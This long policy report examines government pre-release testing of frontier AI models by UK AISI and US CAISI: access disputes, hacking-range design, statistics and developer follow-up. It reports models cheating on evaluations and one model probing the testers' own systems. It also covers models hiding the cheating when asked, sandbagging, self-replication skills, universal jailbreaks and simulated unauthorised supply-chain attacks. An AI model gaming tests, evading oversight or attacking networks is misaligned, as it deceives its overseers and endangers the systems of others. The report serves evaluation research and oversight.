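The industry seemed comfortable with the result. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised CAISI for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". One would expect such praise if the terms let companies refuse, but it does not show that the tests are weak.

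### AISI's agreements and what remains secret

AISI had tested models from several developers for two years before it signed a memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 that extended their relationship from testing to research. Google DeepMind said it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute and publish some work jointly. The planned subjects included how to monitor a model's reasoning, which researchers can study properly only if they see that reasoning in full.

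Microsoft reached agreements with both AISI and CAISI in May 2026. A company with agreements in both countries can give one government deeper access than the other, or show a model to one of them first.

Governments describe these arrangements in announcements of a few paragraphs. On the American side, NIST left out several terms that determine how strong an agreement is:

- whether the company must offer every frontier model or may choose;
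- how many days the testers get, and how long before release;
- whether the company can stop CAISI from publishing a finding;
- how much notice either side must give before leaving.

Some secrecy is justified. A public list of dangerous tasks could help an attacker, and the details of an unreleased model are a legitimate trade secret. But CAISI and AISI could, at little risk, publish terms such as whether testers get three days or three weeks. Readers would then know whether a missing test result meant that an agreement had been broken or that the company had always been free to withhold it.

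### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 the British government learned that these arrangements were fragile. On 1 September Anthropic had released two new models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which TechSpot confirms shared one underlying model. Anyone could buy Fable 5.1, but Mythos 5.1 was only for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

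About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Kelly (2026) described this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model.

Testers who don't get access to a model before its launch can normally buy an account afterwards. AISI could still study Fable 5.1 this way, but only with the safeguards on. Testers could not simply buy access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic decided who could use it even after the launch.

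Anthropic did not publicly explain why it had left AISI out. Its announcement described the model as "only available to a set of US organisations" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The company added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. This suggests that the government had some say in who got access, though it is unclear how much.

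OpenAI, by contrast, let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release on 3 September, two days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. It did so even though it rated Astra's hacking abilities as "critical". The Cabinet Office cited that test in its response to the Financial Times story and said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic.

The Next Web reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. Like Britain, it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to the same report.

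### The White House request

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (summarised in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

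A senior American official told Politico that the request was meant to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives the same reason. The official also said the request was made "because they're American companies" and called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

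The security argument has some merit, because a model that finds flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and American agencies would want time to repair their own systems. But AISI, a testing body in an allied government, has close ties to British intelligence and was not asking to release the model to anyone. The delay also kept British officials from learning what they needed to repair, since British systems run much of the same software.

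The claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with the test of Astra three weeks earlier. Both could be true if American agencies had finished with Astra before AISI began. The policy may also have been newer, or less consistent, than the official suggested.

The timing also leaves Anthropic's motives in doubt. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Politico described a request, not an order, and reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far. Nobody has published the date of the request. If officials made it in August, it would explain Anthropic's decision, but then OpenAI either had permission to share Astra or ignored the request. If they made it later in September, Anthropic had already excluded AISI before being asked.

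### Access returns

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position. According to Reuters' account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

Butcher adds that the change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and that it also covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind. The September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The hold may have been wider than those reports suggested, or other companies may have chosen to wait until the matter was clear.

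The 17 days usually given for the length of the hold is the time between the two newspaper reports. The hold began on an unknown date before 24 September and may have ended before 11 October. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer. It did not have the model when it came out on 1 September, so even if access returned on the day of the Telegraph's report, the institute had been without it for 40 days.

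No terms of the restoration are public. The White House may have dropped its demand to go first or agreed to finish its reviews more quickly. Britain may have promised something about security or publication in return. The reports describe permission for the companies to resume sharing, but they mention no duty to do so and no promise that the White House will not ask them to stop again.

The Next Web suggested in September that Anthropic's next frontier launch would show whether the omission was an exception. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2 by late November. The model's product page does not mention AISI, but this is weak evidence either way, because a company can use an outside test without advertising it there.

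### Who can take access away

AISI can get access to an American model only if the developer is willing to share it and the US government allows it. In June, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In September, a request from the government was apparently enough to block access. The 2024 UK-US agreement on joint testing did not prevent either action.

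CAISI needs only the developer's consent, and its government has shown it can put heavy pressure on a company that refuses. This makes CAISI's access more secure than AISI's, even though CAISI has a much smaller budget.

A developer can also reduce access without openly refusing it. It could give testers three days instead of the previous three weeks, leave the safeguards on, or supply a summary of the model's reasoning rather than the full text. The testing body could still report that it had examined the model before release. Outsiders would probably not notice, because the agreements' terms are mostly secret.

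The Next Web reported differing reactions to the loss of access to Mythos 5.1. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come" and thought that any British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". In his view, Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could bind a company that sells in Britain, but it is less clear that it would secure access if the American government objected.

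McBride's forecast now looks too gloomy, at least in the short term, because Britain recovered its access within weeks without a new law. AISI can offer test findings in return for access. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the episode a "worrying precedent" but pointed out that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If the Americans exclude AISI, they may lose findings their own centre lacks the staff to produce, and developers will lose a skilled tester that costs them little.

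AISI keeps this bargaining position only while it remains better than the alternatives. If CAISI grew to a similar size, the US government would have less reason to want British tests.

RUSI proposes shared standards for access across the industry. Each company now negotiates alone, and one already in dispute with its government is poorly placed to resist pressure. In RUSI's view, a common standard would not remove that pressure, but it would make refusals easier to defend politically. Testers could also use it to show publicly that a developer had given them less time or shallower access than the standard required.

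## What the tests measure and what they have found

Once a testing body has access to a model, it has to design scored tasks that test for a general risk, such as that the model could help criminals break into computers. It then has to decide how much it can conclude from the scores. Outsiders can follow hacking tests most easily, because AISI has published the design and results of several.

### One hacking test from start to finish

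AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, for the risk that a model could attack an organisation's network on its own once somebody ordered it to. AISI had followed this risk since 2023 and had to keep making its tests harder. Two years before the Mythos Preview test, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

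AISI builds two types of task. One is the *capture-the-flag* challenge, in which testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve it. Each challenge tests a narrow skill, such as working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The full set has 96 challenges at four levels of difficulty, and the hardest would normally need a person with ten years' experience.

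A real attack combines many such skills, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are mock networks that models try to take over. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute stopped relying on challenges adapted from public competitions because they were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring that a real defender would use. The team designed its own ranges to fit the attacks it was worried about.

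The main range in the Mythos test was The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could get in from outside. A second range, Cooling Tower, includes operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment.

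Testers then try to get the model to perform at its best, a process they call *elicitation*. AISI can switch off the developer's filters for this. It also used to give agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, but it tightened its rules after the July incident in its own tests.

A model's results also depend on its *scaffold*, the software that lets it run commands and keep track of its work. In an experiment AISI described in December 2025, two weeks of improvements to a scaffold raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points. Matching the old scaffold's results took only about 13% as much computing with the new one.

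Testers measure an agent's budget in *tokens*, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed Mythos up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at the harder challenges and 100 million for each attempt at a range. Few models can process that much text at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple solution, in which the model periodically replaces the text of its earlier work with a summary and continues.

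One attempt at a task is not enough to measure a model's ability, because its answers vary between attempts. Mythos had five attempts at each challenge and ten at The Last Ones.

A computer can check whether the model found the right flag, but testers must choose how to combine the results of repeated attempts. If a model solves a task three times in ten, its average success rate is 30%. Under another common measure, *pass@k*, the task counts as solved if the model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. The average is more useful to somebody who needs a reliable tool, while pass@k is more useful for assessing the threat from an attacker who can keep trying. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* calls pass rates the main statistic in the institute's pre-deployment reports, but warns that they leave out how a model succeeded.

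Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

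AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access, and the test supports that narrow conclusion. The test range had no human defenders and did not penalise actions that would normally set off an alarm, so AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

### GPT-5.5 and the harder range that followed

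Three weeks later AISI published results from the same kind of test for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts and did better than Mythos on a range of capture-the-flag tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives GPT-5.5's completion rate as three in ten and does not explain the change.

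In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It then built harder ones with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). On 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberate route for an attacker to find, so the model has to find one the designers did not intend.

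GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

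These results are remarkable but have important limits. AISI tested the models with their hacking safeguards off. No security team watched the network, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9. The size of that advantage matters because finding a route the testers opened by mistake is less impressive than finding one in a properly configured network.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC nonetheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now. Zero Energy also has a new problem as a test, because if a model succeeds every time, the range cannot show how much better the next model is.

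### The Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its broadest set of results, covering two years of work on more than 30 systems. The report combines the results and does not name the models, so readers can use it to follow progress but not to compare companies. AISI promised regular editions, but its list of publications up to late October 2026 includes only the first.

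AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience. These experts scored 38% in biology, while the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% higher, again in relative terms, or a little over 80%.

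To test whether models can help people with laboratory work as well as answer questions about it, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet (plausible range 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 figure is a ratio of odds, so the ratio of success rates is smaller. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the other group would have, which is less than three times the rate. The result also concerns written procedures. AISI added that novices with a model's help could succeed at hard tasks in a real laboratory, which would be stronger evidence of danger, but it gave no success rates.

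AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Finding one took an expert ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. Both tests were about biological misuse, which developers defend against most heavily, and safeguards in other areas were often much easier to break. More capable models were not noticeably harder to break, so the difference seems to come from how much work a developer puts into its defences.

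AISI also tested skills that a model would need to escape human control, such as getting money and computing power, or copying itself to another machine. The best success rate on 11 such tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. But the tasks were simplified, and models did worst at the later stages, where they had to install a copy and keep it running.

Another concern was *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Models could do this when researchers told them to. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models planning to do it unprompted. It found none, but its automatic monitor would have missed a model that did not write down its intention.

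The results on societal effects were less alarming than those on hacking or biology. Larger models were better at changing people's political views in conversation. In a separate experiment, however, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as those who used internet search. AISI noted that other studies had found worse effects.

### Open-weight models and Kimi K3

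AISI has also measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The gap in hacking skill was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. By mid-2026 it had fallen to between four and seven months.

The newer figure fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on capture-the-flag tasks, and on the range The Last Ones it got as far as a closed model from just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on capture-the-flag tasks, but on the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking. DeepSeek's lag on long attacks was therefore probably more than seven months.

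DeepSeek was much cheaper, however. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. AISI said it had made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the real performance gap may be slightly smaller.

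The next open model, Kimi K3, was stronger. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights later that month. The UK and US institutes tested it together, as they had tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack the mock network.

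Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models. The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The model tries to build a working attack for each flaw, and the most serious outcome lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The leading American models achieved this for 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

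The table shows the published results on The Last Ones for several models. A dash means that AISI's accounts give no average in numbers.

| Model | Complete takeovers | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
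| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | — |

Kimi K3 completed about as many steps on average as Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, which fits the lag AISI had measured. But Kimi K3 also completed one full takeover, only about three months after Mythos became the first model to do so. CAISI called the assessment preliminary because Moonshot's hosting allowed only a selection of tests. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

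The American tests have consistently found Chinese models to be less capable than the leading American ones. CAISI found an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but still behind them.

### What a success or a failure proves

If a model takes over a mock network once, and the testers have ruled out cheating and setup mistakes, then it can do so under those conditions. Further failures show only that it does so unreliably.

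A failure proves much less. Suppose a model fails a task in all ten of its attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. Call its true success rate *p*. The chance that it fails once is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it fails ten times in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. To find the highest rate that the ten failures do not rule out at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

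A model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail all ten attempts in about one test out of twenty. With 100 attempts, a model that succeeds about 3% of the time would fail them all equally often. For more than about 30 attempts, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of this success rate.

Claude Opus 4.6 did not finish The Last Ones in any of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be as high as 26%. GPT-5.5 finished in two of its first ten attempts (20%). Nobody could say with confidence which model was better from complete takeovers alone. The average number of steps completed helps because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

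Small differences between successful models are just as uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65% after three successes in ten attempts, and about 3% to 56% after two. Headlines that GPT-5.5 was slightly behind Mythos on this test range therefore had almost no statistical support. By contrast, 12 successes in 12 attempts put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy, as AISI had set it up, at 78% or more.

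Kimi K3 failed on all 41 browser flaws, which would give an upper limit of about 7% on its success rate, but only for flaws like those in the test. All 41 came from one piece of software, and the model might do better or worse on flaws in other software.

If the true success rate were at the upper limit of 3%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. With Claude Opus 4.6, 100 full attempts at The Last Ones would cost around $8,500. Repeated attempts on a real network would be riskier for the attacker, since each one might alert the defenders.

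The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and the test is sound. If the testers accidentally broke the task, or the scaffold lacks a tool the model needs, the model may fail 1,000 times for the same reason. More attempts reduce the uncertainty from chance but do not correct a flawed test.

### Higher budgets, higher scores

Stopping a test too soon is a common way to make it too hard. This mattered less with older models. AISI explained in early 2026 that they tended to lose track of long tasks or get stuck after a mistake, so a larger computing budget mostly raised the cost. Newer agents can use the extra computing to check their work and try another approach.

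AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how the token budget affects test results. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. Testers who stopped earlier would have concluded that the model could not do these tasks.

The number of tokens a model needs rises with the time the task would take a skilled person. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task and millions on an hour-long task, and it would need billions for a week of work. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important for judging what an agent could do alone.

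AISI also estimates how fast AI is improving. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a human if the model has a given chance of completing it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking tasks at 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate had been every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

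For those estimates, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models could be compared. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper, which would shorten the doubling time by more than a third. The horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

The 14-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because it is an extrapolation. The longest task in AISI's set takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI also timed human experts on only just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The finding that bigger budgets give longer horizons is much more secure than any particular number of hours.

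More computing does not always improve a model's score. On a medical question-answering test, every model stopped improving within its usual computing budget. AISI found the largest gains on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it works. A low score on a hacking test with a small budget is therefore poor evidence of safety, but a small budget may be enough for tests in other fields.

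The practical solution is to test at several budgets and publish how the score changes, as AISI now does. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the result is a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Good tests are therefore expensive, which gives a well-funded testing body an advantage over one that can pay only for short runs.

### When models cheat

Cheating raises scores, whereas a small budget lowers them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the task does not permit, such as looking up the answer or attacking a system outside the test.

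In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models in its study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had attempted to cheat on hacking tasks. It ran each model 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs. An automatic monitor counted the attempts and may have missed some.

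Cheating did not consistently increase or decrease with model capability. AISI thinks a developer's training methods explain much of the variation. Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was an unreliable check, since they often failed to admit it and called it wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either.

Because of a setup error by AISI, one model was given a task that could not be solved honestly. The model tried and failed to reach AISI's own testing systems, and its persistent attempts set off a security alert.

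An attempt to cheat affects a score only if it works and nobody notices. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the centre's old records for successful cheating. They divided it into cases where a model found information that gave away the answer and cases where it satisfied the automatic scorer without doing the task properly. On two public tests, each kind accounted for 0.3% of runs or less, but on an internal hacking test, it accounted for 4.8%.

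These are minimum figures, but they suggest that cheating had only a small effect on most of CAISI's scores in 2025. The effect can be much larger. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating seriously affected.

AISI says that its staff read the records by hand for every capability result it publishes, and that to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated one. This is a good reason to trust its published scores more than those from an automatic benchmark that nobody has checked. However, reviewers can only rule out cheating they recognise, so their checks cannot guarantee that a score is sound. Checking also takes time, which a testing body may not have a few days before a launch.

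### From a dangerous skill to an unsafe release

Companies can reach different release decisions from similar hacking scores because the decision also depends on who will use the model, what its safeguards prevent, and how well possible victims can defend themselves. In spring 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available, although Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) described AISI's results for the two as comparable.

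A release is unsafe only if some users want to cause harm and the model would make them more able to do so. In The Last Ones, AISI's staff gave the model its target and its first access to the network. A criminal would have to arrange both, which some can do. An experienced group might mainly gain speed, while a beginner might gain a new ability. A range tests the model working alone, so measuring how much either would gain requires an uplift study like the one on laboratory procedures.

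AISI and CAISI usually measure the most dangerous skills with safeguards reduced or off, but customers get a model with them on. The Zero Energy result therefore applies to the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra only if someone can get past its safeguards. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested up to 2025, which suggests that a determined expert often could. But an attack that requires seven hours of expert work would be too difficult for many casual attackers, and testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. Users of an open-weight model can remove most of the safeguards themselves.

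Finally, real targets must be weak enough for the attack to succeed. Mock networks without a security team are more like a small firm with old software than a bank. Many organisations are poorly protected, so the model could be a serious danger to them even if it would fail against a bank. Defenders can also use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

How much harm a release adds also depends on what attackers could do without it. Once GPT-5.5 was on sale, keeping Mythos Preview from the public probably prevented less harm than it had a month earlier. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who go further and treat what happened after GPT-5.5's launch as a reason to doubt the alarm about Mythos. After six weeks this is only weak evidence, because GPT-5.5 went on sale with safeguards and victims may not discover or report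 an attack for months.

Defenders can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to estimate roughly how long they have before attackers can get similar capabilities in an open model. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model with the hacking skills of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, would appear between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that the past lag may not predict how quickly open models will match the latest jumps in ability. Even so, a company or government that delays the release of a closed model should expect to gain months, and the delay helps only if defenders repair their systems in that time.

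## Do developers act on the results?

A test result lowers a risk only if somebody acts on it. AISI and CAISI have no legal power to order anyone to act, so they depend on influencing what developers, ministers or possible victims do.

### Influence without legal power

Developers act on results most directly when testers privately tell them about a weakness and they fix it, ideally before release. The AI Security Institute describes this as half the purpose of its work on safeguards; the other half is informing governments. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, said in May 2026 that companies that receive a report "try to fix it, report something back to us." His team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

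Publishing results puts pressure on developers from customers, journalists and rivals, but AISI keeps much of its research private. AISI also shares findings with national security partners and other governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, so warnings can reach others without going through the developer. For example, a power company that learns what a new model can do may repair its own systems whatever the developer decides.

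Testing bodies can also write technical guidance for the whole industry. Governments have some leverage as customers too. CAISI has agreed to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI, so a developer might lose a sale because of a poor result.

Finally, a company may cooperate because it expects legislators to make cooperation compulsory if it refuses. This threat can be implicit, but British MPs came close to stating it in November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed the lack of statutory powers over access to models among ten gaps in the UK's AI safety framework.

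These pressures usually act together. A developer that fixes a flaw after a private report may be concerned about the flaw itself, about the findings being published later, or about a government contract, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

### The argument in five premises

The case that voluntary testing makes models safer depends on five premises:

1. The testers find weaknesses that the developer missed.
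2. The developer learns of them in time.
3. The developer acts.
4. It would not have acted without the test.
5. The risk falls as a result.

A finding has to satisfy all five for the test to have reduced risk in this way. Suppose that four-fifths of findings are new to the developer, that four-fifths of those arrive in time, and so on down the list. The share that ends up lowering the risk is then

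0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about a third. The four-fifths is invented, since nobody has published real figures, but the calculation shows why a list of repairs is not enough to prove the case. Equally, a third could be well worth having if some of those findings would have helped someone make a biological weapon.

### Weaknesses the developer missed

The evidence for the first premise is strong. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director Beaumont (2025) reported that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, in biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST wrote that both companies had described "concrete security improvements" resulting from CAISI's work with AISI.

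The companies' agreement that testing found new flaws is more persuasive than the testers' own claims, because only a developer knows which flaws it was already aware of. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) also gives a reason to expect new findings, since governments have deep expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence analysis. But companies have a reason to talk mainly about the flaws they have fixed, because those make better publicity than the ones still open.

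Counts of vulnerabilities are hard to interpret. Beaumont's list of achievements also includes an exercise with the security company Gray Swan that identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. The higher count does not show that this exercise was more useful than the biosecurity work. Totals depend on what the testers count as one vulnerability, and a single new way past a well-defended model could matter more than thousands of successful attacks on a weak one.

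Testers also miss vulnerabilities. Government and private testers found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 in weeks of testing, but officials heard of a possible jailbreak within three days of its launch.

### Learning of them in time

Anthropic's work with the two governments began as consultations and grew into testing at various stages of a model's development. The testers worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A developer can change a prototype filter easily because no customer relies on it yet. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before launch, so AISI could not help improve that model's safeguards beforehand.

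A test that begins before release can also leave too little time to act on the results. Evidence is scarce because public descriptions of access agreements do not say how many days testers get. The assessment of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 is a partial example. The testers could run only some of their tests on the developer's servers, and the developer planned to publish the weights within weeks. After that, a repair could not reach downloaded copies.

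Even a long testing period before release may come too late for some risks. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. If a company's own staff and agents use a powerful model for months before launch, a fix made just before launch cannot prevent harm during those months.

### The GPT-5 repairs

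The most specific claim about repairs concerns GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Marta Granados Hernández, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, writes that AISI found more than a dozen flaws that people could have exploited to make biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release.

The lawyer Tom Whittaker gives a more modest account in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, which summarises what OpenAI published about the work. He writes that more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent led to fixes, but he does not say that OpenAI fixed all of them or finished before release.

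The modest version is safer to rely on. Granados Hernández also writes that AISI warned that Mythos Preview could hack "previously secure critical infrastructure", but AISI's conclusion was about small, weakly defended company networks, and the model failed to complete the test range that included industrial equipment. Her description of the GPT-5 flaws may also be loose, since a jailbreak gets dangerous answers out of a model but does not supply the materials or skill to build a weapon.

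OpenAI fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, the only repair time Whittaker reports. A fix that quick is valuable even for a product already on sale. It also suggests that OpenAI took the report seriously, though the flaws may have been easy to fix.

Kanishka Narayan, then a minister in AISI's parent department, made a broader claim to the British Parliament in March 2026. He said AISI had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had "addressed prior to release". Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, carries his answer under the title *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers are expected to correct false statements to Parliament, so the claim deserves some weight. But "addressed" could mean anything from rebuilding a filter to deciding to monitor the problem.

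DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 is less helpful than one might expect in showing whether developers act on test results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite it for their statement that AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, but this does not show that developers fixed them. In its summary of the year, DSIT praised AISI for testing more than 30 models and securing access agreements.

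AISI's work falls under DSIT's goal of "technology you can trust". The only key indicator for that goal is the share of adults who report seeing potentially harmful material online, which was 66% in mid-2025. Whether developers act on AISI's findings would have little effect on that figure.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore almost certainly fixed some problems after government tests, and fixed at least one very quickly. The evidence does not show that they fixed everything, and it shows little about other developers.

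### Releases that went ahead with weaknesses

By December 2025, AISI had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, and companies still released these systems or kept them on sale. This does not prove they ignored the tests, because nobody knows how to build a capable model that no expert can jailbreak. A developer can fix many flaws and still release a model that AISI can break, so it has to decide how much remaining weakness to accept.

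GPT-6 Astra is harder to assess. AISI had the model before its release on 3 September 2026, and reported that month that in simulations the model attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. It is not public when OpenAI learned of this finding. OpenAI may have received it too late to act on it, or judged that its safeguards were good enough. If OpenAI knew before the release and changed nothing, the case would be strong evidence against the premise that developers act on test results.

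Developers normally describe such decisions in a *system card*, a document that reports a new model's abilities, risks and test results. A card that mentions AISI or CAISI confirms that some testing took place. It is useful evidence that the developer fixed a problem only if it also states what the testers found, what the developer changed, and whether the testers tried the model again. Without those details, naming a government tester mostly just makes the product somewhat more credible.

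The Commons committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". If a developer agrees that a flaw is serious, it has its own reasons to fix it, so a testing body's influence matters most when the developer disagrees. The published successes include no clear example of AISI or CAISI persuading a reluctant company.

### Earlier promises, and companies that stay out

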